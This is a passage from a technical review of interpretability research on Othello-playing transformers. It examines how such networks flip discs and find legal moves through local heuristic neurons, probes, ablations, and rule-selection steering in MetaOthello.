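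Copying fits the "bag of heuristics" picture less neatly than L1N421 does. Different heads cover different regions of the board, but they all do much the same thing, taking a disc's recent colour and adjusting it for whose turn it is. This is closer to a general procedure, and it lets the network use information from earlier boards without updating them one at a time. However, it covers only the part of U that leaves discs unchanged, so the network still has to determine which discs flip.

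### Looking for neurons that flip discs

In the D3 example, the change back to "yours" came mainly from one neuron, L1N1411. Judging by its weights, it is active when a player who already holds C2 has played F5, G6 or H7, and a diagonal line of discs connects that square to C2. This rule is much closer to U than L1N421's is, because it includes the disc at the end of the run. It is still a local heuristic, since it works for only one diagonal and one end square.

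The student then tested whether neurons like this one account for flips in general. Each rule specified an end square, a direction and the number of discs between the end square and the new disc, which gives roughly a thousand possible rules. The student counted a neuron as matching a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was sufficiently higher when the rule applied than when it did not. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, while some had many, especially in later layers.

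For each move, the student worked out which rules applied, kept the neurons that matched them and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the matching neurons were responsible for the flips, the "flipped" readings should have changed much as they did in the intact network. In most layers, the result was no better than replacing every neuron's activation. It was better only in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons untouched.

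The student had expected the experiment to work, and takes its failure as mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out interpretable rules. The student also notes that the test covered only one set of rules, that the threshold for matching neurons to rules could have been stricter, and that the code may have had a bug, since the student had checked it thoroughly on only one example.

Another reason for caution is that L1N421 itself would not fit any of the rules in this test, because its condition doesn't include the end of a run. A network could compute flips with hundreds of such neurons, each sometimes wrong, with others correcting the mistakes. Removing all but a few neurons would also remove those corrections. The failure is therefore evidence against a version of the heuristics account in which each neuron correctly handles a few complete cases. It is much weaker evidence against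 a version in which neurons correct each other's mistakes, and it is no positive evidence for a general rule.

The thesis project also found, surprisingly, that the network's most probable move was still nearly always legal when the student reduced the residual stream entering the final MLP to just the stream after layer 0 and the output of the attention heads in layer 7. On 1,024 games, that move was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact network. The F1 score for the predicted legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

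So the final MLP still mostly works without direct access to what layers 1 to 6 added at the current position. But the attention heads in layer 7 still read the full stream and can pass on whatever the MLP needs. Performance dropped more when the student removed other combinations of layers and positions. The result is relevant to how information about legal moves reaches the output, but it has little bearing on how the network flips discs.

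### How much of flipping the heuristics account explains

The researchers who found L1N421 conjecture that the network works out colours by adding up a very large number of similar heuristics. Their best guess is that the network's whole algorithm is a collection of such heuristics, though they can't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

Besides L1N421, the other evidence offered about colours is that the probe's readings of individual squares often fluctuate from layer 0 to layer 4 before settling. Many unreliable heuristics, each pushing a reading up or down, would produce this pattern, but a more general procedure that starts with rough colours and improves them in each layer might too. The measurements also used one probe, trained on layer 6, for every layer, so some of the fluctuation could come from the probe fitting the earlier layers poorly.

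The heuristics account of flipping therefore rests on one circuit that researchers have traced in detail and a conjecture about the rest. L1N1411 and the AND gate in the smaller network are further examples of local computation, but each comes from a single game. Nobody in this line of work has yet shown that a set of such circuits accounts for most flips, or that removing one produces the mistakes the account predicts. The researchers who studied L1N421 proposed rebuilding the network by hand from the heuristics they discovered, which would be a demanding test. If the rebuilt network flipped discs correctly across many games, that would be strong evidence for their account.

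The experiments on colour copying found something fairly general in the attention heads, but none of the work described here has found a component that takes a new disc and a direction and flips the right run anywhere on the board. The gaps are not evidence for a general flipping rule. The researchers have much broader evidence about legal moves, where they examined hundreds of neurons.

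## How Othello-GPT works out which moves are legal

Under the legality rule V, a move is legal exactly when its square is empty and, in at least one of the eight directions, an unbroken run of one or more opposing discs starts next to that square and is followed by one of the mover's own discs. Researchers have found hundreds of neurons in Othello-GPT that each detect a few of the cases this rule covers.

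### Counting the cases

The board is finite, so a long enough list could replace V. Each entry would give an empty square, a direction and the number of opposing discs in the run. In mine/yours coding, for example, C1 is legal if it is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine. It is also legal if it is empty, D2 and E3 are both yours and F4 is mine. This diagonal continues to H6, so it gives C1 four entries, for runs of one to four discs.

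In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues call these entries board patterns and count 1,036 of them. The count is easy to check. A run of n discs takes up n + 2 squares, including the empty square and the mover's disc at the other end. On a line of L squares this fits in L − n − 1 places, and the empty square can be at either end, so the line has 2(L − n − 1) patterns with a run of that length. Adding these up over all the lines on the board gives:

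| Opposing discs in the run | Rows | Columns | Diagonals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 144 | 336 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 48 | 48 | 36 | 132 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 336 | 336 | 364 | 1,036 |

Some of these patterns can't occur in a game. The four centre squares have 19 patterns each, but they already hold discs when play begins, so nobody plays there. Removing those 76 patterns leaves 960, between 15 and 18 for each of the 60 playable squares. A network with 8 layers of 2,048 MLP neurons has plenty of room for a list that long.

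### Neurons that detect patterns

Lin and colleagues counted an MLP neuron as active when its activation was above a threshold. Across 60,000 boards, they compared whether each neuron was active with which patterns were present. They call a neuron a pattern neuron if it is active when the board contains any of a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal.

The match between a neuron's activity and its patterns was scored with F1. A score above 0.99 requires that over 98% of the boards that activate the neuron contain one of its patterns, and that over 98% of the boards containing one of its patterns activate the neuron. 610 neurons score above 0.99, mostly in the second half of the network.

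Each of these neurons is a local heuristic because it applies to only one target square. But a neuron with an F1 score above 0.99 must be sensitive to nearly everything V requires in the cases it covers, unlike the flipping neuron L1N421, which ignores the colours of the discs.

In layers 4 to 6 alone, the researchers found at least one such neuron for 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the cutoff to an F1 score of 0.9 raised this to 90.6%. If these percentages are of the full 1,036 patterns, coverage of the 960 that can actually occur is higher, at about 81% and 98%, because no neuron could learn to detect the other 76.

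The percentages count every pattern on the list equally, although some turn up in most games and others, such as a run of six discs along an edge, must be rare. They therefore don't measure the share of legal moves covered. The uncovered patterns could matter very little for the network's predictions, or a good deal if some of them are common. A move can also be legal along several lines, so the network might get it right while missing one of its patterns.

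### The effect of removing pattern neurons

A neuron could match a pattern perfectly without affecting the output. To test whether the pattern neurons affect it, Lin and colleagues ablated each one on games that contained one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of each other move by only 0.03%. These figures are apparently percentage points, since gains of 0.03 on each of the 59 other moves would roughly offset the loss. On a board with ten legal moves, the probability of the neuron's move would fall from the 10% it should get to about 8.5%.

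The effect is specific to the right move but small. No single neuron in these layers is essential to the moves it supports.

Pattern neurons in layer 7, the last layer, detect the same kind of pattern as those in earlier layers, but they lower the score of the move instead of raising it. Ablating one of them raised the probability of its move by 15% on average.

The researchers suggest that this comes from training on random games, which rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. A move that is legal along three lines may get support from three sets of pattern neurons, so without correction it could score higher than a move that is legal along only one. Neurons in layer 7 could lower these high scores. Whether or not this explanation is right, the result means that we can't infer a neuron's effect on the output from the pattern it detects.

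### Move numbers and neighbouring discs

Some neurons, such as neuron 18 in layer 0, respond more to the stage of the game than to the moves. Lin and colleagues call these clock neurons. The neurons appear to get the move number from the part of the input that marks each move's place in the sequence.

The move number helps predict which moves are legal. Nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves, because the game starts in the centre and each new disc must go next to an existing one. Corners and edges are more likely to be legal later. The researchers therefore suspect that clock neurons raise or lower the scores of moves according to the phase of the game.

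This would be a statistical shortcut, since V depends only on the board and the turn. A program that applied V to an accurate board would gain nothing from the move number. However, the researchers did not test what the clock neurons are for, and the neurons could have another purpose, such as helping the network keep track of whose turn it is.

The network's provisional scores for each move are a second sign of shortcuts. The researchers obtained these scores by applying the network's final step to the residual stream after each layer. The scores of legal moves rose gradually from layer to layer. Among illegal moves, empty squares next to a disc tended to score higher than other squares. The researchers suspect that the network uses the heuristic "this square has an occupied neighbour", which is necessary for a legal move but not sufficient. Pattern neurons that are weakly active when only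 part of their pattern is present might produce the same scores.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

Lin and colleagues looked only for neurons that match patterns from the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues, uses a method that can also find other conditions.

For each neuron, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from facts about the board. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no checks, where each answer determines the next check. The facts were whether each square is mine, yours or empty, where the latest move was, and which discs it flipped. They trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four checks in a row.

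For a neuron that detects the shortest pattern on the C1 diagonal, a decision tree could check whether D2 is yours, then whether E3 is mine, then whether C1 is empty. It would predict a high activation if all three are true and a low one otherwise. Each path to a high activation is a list of conditions that must all hold. The neuron's full description is the set of these lists, and satisfying any one list is enough to predict a high activation.

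The researchers measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts. In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Two simpler methods, a sparse weighted sum of the same facts and an older rule-learning algorithm, did worse.

Singh and colleagues call these 913 neurons "rule-based", meaning that a short logical condition describes each one fairly well. The term doesn't imply that a neuron applies a general rule, and most of their examples are local heuristics that name particular squares. Some of the 913 may not be about legal moves, since a decision tree would fit equally well if a neuron simply responded to a flipped disc on G2.

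A pattern with a run of n discs involves n + 2 squares, so a tree's four checks can fully specify it only if the run has one or two discs. That leaves out 440 of the 1,036 patterns. The researchers acknowledge that their trees may describe neurons with longer conditions poorly, so the count of 913 could underestimate how many neurons follow logical conditions.

To test the descriptions, they replaced the well-fitted neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. This is the best evidence so far that local conditions capture what these neurons contribute to the network's predictions. It is also a step towards rebuilding the network by hand from its heuristics, a test that Lin and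 colleagues proposed.

It is only part of that test, however, because the attention heads and the neurons without a good tree kept their original activations. The trees also take the true board as their input. This makes little difference in layers 5 and 6, because the network's own representation of the board is nearly always right by then. In earlier layers, the replacement neurons receive information that the network may not yet have computed. The result is therefore better evidence about V than about the update rule U.

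Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board that pattern neurons could read. They removed the directions their probe had found at the end of layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, the same as guessing randomly between mine, yours and empty. They conclude that there is only one copy. But a probe that always gave a square's most common contents would usually score higher than 33%, so the new probe may have trained badly.

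### Removing the neurons for one pattern

The trees also allow a more targeted ablation. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns with one opposing disc each, one on a diagonal and the other on a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then used the trees to find all the neurons that should respond to the target pattern and set those neurons to zero.

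If the descriptions are right, the move should lose much of its probability on boards with the target pattern but little on boards where the control pattern makes the same move legal. The researchers compared the two kinds of board in 500 test games, leaving out boards with both patterns.

The results were weaker for the 12 squares around the centre, where the researchers think the neurons share more functions. They therefore also report averages for the other 48 squares.

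| Effect on the move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score before conversion to a probability | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cases where probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it fell below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
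| Cases where it fell below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is clearly larger for the target than for the control on every measure, so the neurons do help produce the moves their descriptions predict. Singh and colleagues summarise the difference as roughly 5 to 10 times, but that fits only the last two rows for the 48 squares. With all 60 squares, the same rows give a factor of three or four, and the average falls differ by a factor of about two. The 60-square figures are the safer guide, because the researchers left out the central squares after seeing poor results there.

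The ablations rarely made the network treat the move as illegal. In one example, D1's score fell from 8.6 to 4.0, which must have cut its probability by almost 99%, but D1 still ranked among the legal moves because illegal moves scored about 2.2. In a less typical example, its score fell to 1.6, below some illegal moves. Accuracy, measured by whether the N highest-scoring moves are all legal when N moves are legal, fell only from 99.996% to 99.4%.

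### Why the network still finds the move

Across all 60 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about 71% of cases. Singh and colleagues take this incomplete effect as a sign that the network also predicts legal moves in ways their method misses. This is reasonable, but those other ways could involve more neurons of the same kind, and several features of the experiments would lead us to expect small effects even if the network used only pattern neurons to predict legal moves.

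One possible explanation is that several neurons detect the same pattern. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step and so favors spare copies of useful computations. The two sets of ablations fit this explanation. Removing one pattern neuron at a time lowered the move's probability by 1.5 percentage points on average, while removing every neuron that the trees linked to a pattern lowered it by about 6. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

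The trees are also likely to miss some relevant neurons. A neuron that responds to the target pattern and to several longer ones may not have a good four-step description, in which case it would stay active during the ablation.

The move may also be legal for a second reason. The comparison leaves out boards that contain both the target and the control pattern, but each square has at least 13 other patterns. If one of those is present, the network should still predict the move after the ablation. This would make the effect look smaller without being evidence against the descriptions.

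Later layers may also compensate. If neurons in layer 7 normally lower the score of a strongly supported move, they may lower it less when the move has less support. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may repair its computation in a similar way after an edit to the board.

So small ablation effects are weak evidence against the heuristics account, but for now they limit it to a partial explanation. To show that pattern neurons are sufficient, researchers would have to keep them and remove everything else in the network that could choose a move, which nobody has done. To test whether they are necessary, researchers could take boards where exactly one pattern makes a move legal and remove every neuron that responds to that pattern. If the network still gave the move its full probability, something else would have to be supporting it.

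The 1,135 layer-5 neurons without a good tree are similarly ambiguous. Some may still be computing the colours of discs. Others may respond to longer patterns or perform several functions at once, and some may contribute to a computation that can only be understood by looking at many neurons or attention heads together. Singh and colleagues think the network combines rule-like neurons with more distributed mechanisms. None of this shows that the unexplained neurons carry out V by a general rule, because how well a small tree fits depends on the tree as well as the neuron.

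There is more positive evidence for a second method late in the game, when the network often finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues also found that their board probes become less accurate then. They could not tell whether the network stops tracking the full board because it has an easier way to find legal moves, or needs another way because it tracks the board poorly. Either way, the simpler method they suggest would be another heuristic.

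### Reading legality from the activations

A different approach is to look for legality itself in the network's activations, without asking which neurons compute it. Cao and colleagues divide illegal moves into three kinds:

- moves on an occupied square
- moves on an empty square that flank no opposing discs
- moves that would be legal if it were the other player's turn

Researchers took positions from 800 games, replaced the next move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5, at the new move's token. One probe distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%). A second probe, trained to identify the kind of violation as well, was 78% accurate (chance is 25%). It was least reliable on moves to occupied squares.

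These accuracies are well above chance, even though the network was trained only on legal games and so had no direct reason to record whether the last move was legal. The probe is least accurate on occupied squares, which is surprising because the network records these so early. Part of the difficulty may be that the new move itself marks its square as occupied, so the probe needs information about what the square contained before the move.

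Cao and colleagues present these results as a shift from studying states to studying rules. But the legality of a particular move is a single fact, like the colour of a particular disc. A probe that decodes legality detects part of V's *output*, which could come from a general test in eight directions, from 960 separate patterns or from a large table. A probe is also close to guaranteed to be able to decode legality for the move the network is about to predict. The network's final scores are weighted sums of the residual stream, so if they separate legal moves from illegal ones, the residual stream must contain that information in linear form by the last layer.

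For a move already in the sequence, the probe might not need an explicit record of legality. Every legal move flips at least one disc, and the network represents which discs the latest move flipped, so a probe could do quite well by checking whether any disc has flipped. Cao and colleagues did not test whether their probe does this. If it does, it depends on the network's version of U at least as much as on V.

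The same probe works for moves all over the board, so information about legality must be in a similar form for different squares. This seems more general than a list of unrelated facts, but it does not show how the network works out which moves are legal. Sixty separate groups of pattern neurons, one for each playable square, could all add the same "legal" direction to the residual stream.

### A detector without labels

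The probes need examples of illegal moves to learn from. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs only legal games for comparison. It measures how far the residual stream moves from one position to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

Here z_t is the vector after layer 5 at move t. The researchers compare each step's length with the usual length at that point in a legal game. They then compare the four steps beginning at the suspect move with the four before it, and treat unusually short steps as a sign of an illegal move.

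The detector had an AUROC of about 0.68. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen illegal move a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance. It did best on moves that flank nothing (0.76) and was only slightly better than chance on moves to occupied squares (0.60). At the researchers' preferred threshold, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. The AUROC rose to about 0.75 when the researchers first converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network used for sparse dictionary learning.

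It's not clear why illegal moves produce shorter steps. In mine/yours coding they should produce longer ones, because an illegal move flips no discs and only flipped discs keep their labels. The steps might be shorter because the network's representation of the board becomes weaker or less certain after an input unlike anything in its training. Cao and colleagues describe the link between step length and illegality as a correlation and leave causal tests, such as pushing the activations towards an illegal move, to later work. So far, the detector shows that illegal moves disturb the network, which doesn't require the network to contain V in any particular form.

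### Illegal moves in games the network generates

Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's most probable move is illegal only 0.01% of the time. But the network also gives small probabilities to illegal moves, and these add up over a whole game if it chooses each move at random according to its own probabilities. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games this way, 115 contained an illegal move.

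The reported probability of an illegal move also rises to 7.1% by move 58. The main text describes this as the probability that the next move is illegal, but the appendix defines it as the probability of at least one illegal move up to that point. By the appendix's definition, the average is only about 0.13% per move.

The network's mistakes could test the heuristics account. Lin and colleagues suggest that errors may come from rare cases that the heuristics handle badly. If so, when the network gives an illegal move a noticeable probability, we should usually find either a pattern neuron that is active when its pattern is absent or a mistake in the decoded board. The network should also give a legal move too little probability when no neuron covers the only line that makes it legal. The 115 flawed games would be a good place to look for the first kind of error. The second kind doesn't produce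 illegal moves, so finding it would require comparing the probabilities of all the legal moves on each board.

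## One board representation under different rules: the MetaOthello experiments

In most of the experiments so far, each network learned a single game, so it saw the board with only one set of rules. To separate the two, Chawla and colleagues built MetaOthello, a family of games that share the 8×8 board but differ in their rules or their tokens, and trained single networks on pairs of these games.

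| Game | Starting board | Legality rule V | Update rule U | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Standard | Flank at least one opposing disc | Flip every flanked disc | Standard |
| NoMidFlip | Standard | Same as Classic | Flip only the two discs at the ends of each flanked run | Standard |
| DelFlank | Discs spread out | Depends on what is next to the square | Remove the flanked discs | Standard |
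| Iago | Standard | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Scrambled |

NoMidFlip changes only U. A move that flanks one or two discs in a line has the same result as in Classic, but if it flanks three or more, the discs in the middle keep their colour. The legal moves in the two games can therefore differ only because the boards differ.

DelFlank changes the starting board and both rules. Flanked discs leave the board, so players can use those squares again. Unlike in Classic, a list of past moves is not enough to find the empty squares.

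Iago is a control. It has the same rules as Classic, but a fixed permutation reassigns the tokens, so the token for D3 in one game might stand for G7 in the other.

Chawla and colleagues generated 20 million games of each variant by playing random legal moves. Their networks, like Othello-GPT, have 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The researchers trained single-variant networks on 20 million games and mixed networks on 40 million, half from each of two variants. The input doesn't label the variant, so a mixed network has to infer it from the moves.

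The number of legal moves varies a great deal between these games, which makes ordinary error rates hard to compare. The researchers instead use a score called α:

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖R)

P is the ideal prediction, Q is the network's prediction and R is a uniform guess over all tokens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect prediction scores 1, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. P accounts for any uncertainty about which game the moves come from, so a mixed network can score 1 only if it also weighs the two games correctly. The mixed networks learned to predict both their games and to distinguish between them.

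### Editing one game's board with the other game's probe

For each mixed network, the researchers trained one linear board probe on Classic games and another on the second game. They used each probe to edit the board in both games. A probe trained on the other game worked nearly as well as one trained on the game being edited.

The probes also point in similar directions. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the average cosine similarity between matching directions, such as "D4 is mine" in each game, is about 0.95, where 1 means identical. For Classic and DelFlank it is about 0.67, still far above the near-zero similarity expected of two random directions in 512 dimensions. The similarity rises above 0.90 after a rotation, a change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles the same.

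The figure after rotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a board probe has only 192 directions, three for each square, and a rotation in 512 dimensions has many free parameters. If the directions for different squares were mostly at right angles in both games, some rotation would align the two sets well even if the network had learned the two board representations independently. The cross-game edits are better evidence because they change what the network predicts.

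The rotation is more convincing for Iago because the researchers used it to intervene on the network. They found a single rotation that works across layers, ran the mixed network on moves in Classic tokens, and rotated the residual stream partway through. When they did this at any of the first seven of the eight layers, the network predicted Iago moves nearly as well as it did on ordinary Iago games. The later layers processed the rotated vector as if the game had been in Iago tokens. After the eighth layer, where only the conversion to scores remains, the rotation worked at the start of the game but got worse as the game went on.

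An earlier experiment found less sharing. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, trained networks on Othello games written in two "languages" that used different tokens for the same moves. They trained a nonlinear probe on one language and tested it on the other. It classified only 53% of squares correctly when the languages had no tokens in common, but 97% when they shared four. The two results are compatible because a probe carried over unchanged would miss a board that the network had stored in rotated form, and Iago's board matches Classic's only after a rotation.

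Hua and colleagues also found that a shared board representation doesn't guarantee that what a network learns in one language will carry over to the other. They first trained networks only on games with the same three opening moves, then trained them further on a wider range of games in one language. Even when the two languages shared tokens and their board representations aligned, the network's play in the other language did not improve. It did improve when both languages had used one common set of output tokens from the start. So a network can represent the board the same way for two languages while the way it chooses moves from that representation stays partly separate.

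The common code may also result from training on both games at once. *Convergent World Representations* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks that learn about cities. Different tasks produced representations with different shapes, but training on several tasks together made them converge. Two networks trained separately on Classic and DelFlank might not represent the board so similarly.

If one code for the state can serve two sets of rules, as the cross-game edits suggest, then finding that code in Othello-GPT or a similar network does not tell us which rules the network applies. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not measure it. DelFlank supports it best, because both of its rules differ from Classic's, whereas a network could find legal moves in NoMidFlip the same way as in Classic.

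The inference is about how the network encodes a board, but the board's contents can be much more informative about the update rule. For example, if a probe finds that the middle disc of a flanked run of three has kept its colour, the board fits NoMidFlip's update rule and not Classic's.

### One sequence of moves, two boards

In the sequence D6, C6, B6, D3, D2, Black moves first. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White starts on D5 and E4. Each of the first four moves flips one disc, so the board is the same in both games up to that point. Black then plays D2, which leaves three white discs, D3, D4 and D5, between the black discs on D2 and D6.

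```
   Before D2              Classic                NoMidFlip
   (Black to move)        (White to move)        (White to move)

2 3 4 5 6              2 3 4 5 6              2 3 4 5 6
   B . . . . B            B . . . . B            B . . . . B
   C . . . . B            C . . . . B            C . . . . B
   D . W W W B            D B B B B B            D B B W B B
   E . . W B .            E . . W B .            E . . W B .

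                          White may play:        White may play:
                          B7 C2 C4 E6            B7 C2 D1 D7 E6 F6
```

The two boards differ only at D4, but that makes C4 legal only in Classic and D1, D7 and F6 legal only in NoMidFlip. V is the same in both games, so these differences come entirely from U.

The sequence is equally likely in both games, because each move was chosen from the same set of legal moves. The ideal prediction therefore gives each game a weight of one half:

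| White's move | Probability in Classic | Probability in NoMidFlip | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B7, C2 or E6 | 1/4 each | 1/6 each | 20.8% each |
| C4 | 1/4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| D1, D7 or F6 | 0 | 1/6 each | 8.3% each |

A reply of C4 from White rules out NoMidFlip. If White plays B7 instead, which is legal in both games, Classic's weight rises to 60%, because B7 is one of four legal moves in Classic and one of six in NoMidFlip.

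To make the ideal prediction, a network needs D4's colour under each update rule, or something equivalent, and an estimate of which game is being played. The shared board code makes the first requirement awkward because, with White to move, D4 is "yours" in Classic but "mine" in NoMidFlip.

The network seems to handle this by using slightly different codes for the two games where necessary. The more often a square's state differs between the games, the less similar its directions are in the two probes. By the last layer, the probability of a difference accounts for 95% of the variation in similarity across squares. The "empty" directions are nearly identical, as expected, because the same moves leave the same squares occupied in both games.

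The NoMidFlip probe recovers some of the colours that differ from Classic's, most accurately at layer 5, but it becomes less reliable as the game goes on. This suggests that the network keeps at least some information about both boards while it is uncertain which game is being played.

### The part of the network that selects the rules

Chawla and colleagues also looked for the network's estimate of which game is being played. They trained linear probes to predict the correct weight for Classic from the activations at each layer, and another probe to predict it from the list of moves alone. In layers 1 to 4, the activation probes did no better than the move probe. From layer 5 on, they were about 90% accurate. The network therefore computes something about the game's identity that a weighted sum of the moves doesn't provide.

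To find which components do this, the researchers ablated them one at a time. The results pointed to three: the MLP in layer 4, attention head 5 in layer 5, and the MLP in layer 5. Their order suggests that each has a different role, though ablation can't confirm it. Since the evidence about which game it is comes from many earlier moves, the layer-4 MLP could prepare that evidence at each position, the head could collect it at the current position, and the layer-5 MLP could turn it into a choice.

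The researchers then steered the network on sequences that are possible in both games by adding a vector that points from one game towards the other. Without steering, Classic's share of the prediction was 0.48, about even with NoMidFlip's. Steering towards Classic raised the share to 0.68. Steering towards NoMidFlip had a larger effect, lowering it to 0.01, so the network almost completely stopped predicting as if the game were Classic.

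When the researchers steered one layer at a time, steering at layer 5 had a clear effect, while steering at the layers before and after it had little. Steering at layer 5 barely changed the NoMidFlip board that probes decoded in later layers, even on the squares where the games differ.

This combination is strange because Classic and NoMidFlip have the same legality rule, so a network that applied it to a single board could change its predictions only if the board changed. One explanation is that both versions of D4 are already present by layer 5, and the selecting mechanism determines which of them the later layers use. Another is that the later layers get some of their information about legal moves from outside the part of the activations that the board probes read. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the two boards seem interchangeable when edited, yet hold different information about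 the same moves. They suggest that linear methods may not be enough to explain this.

The first explanation also affects what "selecting the rules" means. Othello-GPT does most of its work on flipped discs before the later layers. If the mixed network is similar, a mechanism in layers 4 and 5 acts too late to switch between two ways of flipping discs, and would instead select between two results of U that earlier layers had already computed.

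*Test, then Route* (2026) found a comparable separation in language models for a much simpler kind of rule. Its prompts contain a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat", along with eight examples. Copying activations from one run of the model into another showed that a band of middle layers represents whether the condition is true separately from which word is the answer. Replacing the activations in that band reverses the answer. The prompt states the rule and the model has to apply it, while a MetaOthello network has to learn both sets of rules during training and infer which one applies.

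### An early choice between Classic and DelFlank

The network trained on Classic and DelFlank settles on one game much sooner. DelFlank usually allows many more moves, so any particular sequence is much less likely to come from it. Suppose Classic allowed 5 moves at every turn and DelFlank allowed 20. After five moves that are legal in both games, Classic would be 4⁵, or about 1,000, times as likely.

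Uncertain cases are rare in the training data. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one beyond move 12. Keeping a DelFlank board for a long sequence that is also legal in Classic would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the network's training loss.

On such sequences, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 classified only about 67% of squares correctly, compared with about 99% for the Classic probe. The same probe is highly accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. The network apparently computes the Classic board and mostly doesn't compute the DelFlank board.

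For DelFlank, steering at layer 5 does almost nothing, although it worked there for NoMidFlip. Steering in the first few layers moves the predictions strongly towards legal DelFlank moves, achieving about 75% of the possible improvement in α early in the game and about 30% by move 30. It also changes the board representation: steering at layer 1 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%.

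This result bears more directly on the update rule than any result from the NoMidFlip network. An early push towards DelFlank changes the state the network then computes from the same moves, as we would expect if it had switched to a different way of working out the board. The switch is only partial, since 77.4% is well short of a correct board. DelFlank also has a different starting position, so some of the improvement could come from correcting the initial discs rather than removing flanked ones.

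### What the selecting mechanism adds to the case for encoded rules

The MetaOthello experiments offer some evidence that networks encode rules as well as states. These networks contain machinery specific to a set of rules, and researchers can use it to switch the predictions from one game to another without changing the input.

Some difference of this kind had to exist, because a network that treated the two games identically could not predict both well. But the difference could have been spread over thousands of neurons, with no single direction that shifted the predictions from one game to the other. Finding it in a few components, and being able to steer it, is therefore a discovery about how the NoMidFlip network is organised.

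This finding concerns only selection, however. Chawla and colleagues did not trace how the network finds a flanked run, flips its ends or removes its discs. All of these experiments could give the same results whether the network chooses between two general rules or between two large collections of local heuristics.

The details may also depend on the networks. The researchers used one architecture, trained each network once with the same random seed, and always mixed two games in equal parts. After another training run, the selecting mechanism might be in different components, and a network trained with only 1% NoMidFlip games might not keep two versions of D4.

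NoMidFlip offers a good way to study flipping. When a move at A4 flanks discs on B4, C4 and D4, the update that Othello-GPT's neuron L1N421 makes to those squares would be right for all three in Classic but wrong for C4 in NoMidFlip. A mixed network built from such neurons would need other neurons to correct C4, but only when the game might be NoMidFlip. Researchers could look for those corrections by comparing runs of three discs with runs of two, where the games agree.

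## Small systems with a known update rule: shortcuts, state tracking and modular addition

None of the Othello experiments has found a component that carries out the whole update rule U. This result is hard to interpret without knowing what such a component would look like or whether a transformer could contain one. Researchers can study both questions in systems small enough for them to write U down in full.

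### Why a transformer can't update the board move by move

A recurrent neural network keeps an internal state h and applies the same learned function g at every step:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t)

Here u_t is the input at step t, and the equation has the same form as an update rule. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recurrent network can track any system with finitely many states as long as g can represent U. The network applies g again for each new input, however long the sequence is.

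A transformer also reuses its weights at every position in the sequence, but each layer has its own weights and runs only once, so Othello-GPT can't update the board move by move through a whole game. Even if a single layer could carry out U completely, which is a generous assumption, each move would take another layer. In the opening E3, D3, C3, D2, C4, the square D4 flips on every move after the first, so the model would quickly run out of layers.

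| Move | D4 after the move | Earliest layer that could produce the new board |
|---|---|---|
| 1. E3 (Black) | black | 0 |
| 2. D3 (White) | white | 1 |
| 3. C3 (Black) | black | 2 |
| 4. D2 (White) | white | 3 |
| 5. C4 (Black) | black | 4 |

Layer 0 can work out the first board at the position of E3, because the starting board never varies. At the position of D3, layer 0 can read only the token for E3, so the network can't apply U to the first board until layer 1. Each further move needs one more layer. Layer 7, the last layer, would produce the eighth board, and the network would never finish the ninth.

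The same argument rules out a single component that does all the flipping. Suppose that component were in layer 3. To work out whether a move at C3 flips D4, it would need D4's colour after the previous move, which is its own output one position earlier in the sequence. That output can't be read before layer 4. The network would therefore need copies of the component in successive layers, or the component would have to work from information less complete than the previous board.

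Othello-GPT's flipping heuristics seem to supply one kind of unfinished information, rough colours that later layers correct. The network could instead finish one region of the board before starting the next, but it would waste layers whenever play stayed in one region. The argument therefore makes a collection of heuristics more plausible, though it doesn't exclude a general rule that works on the whole list of moves at once.

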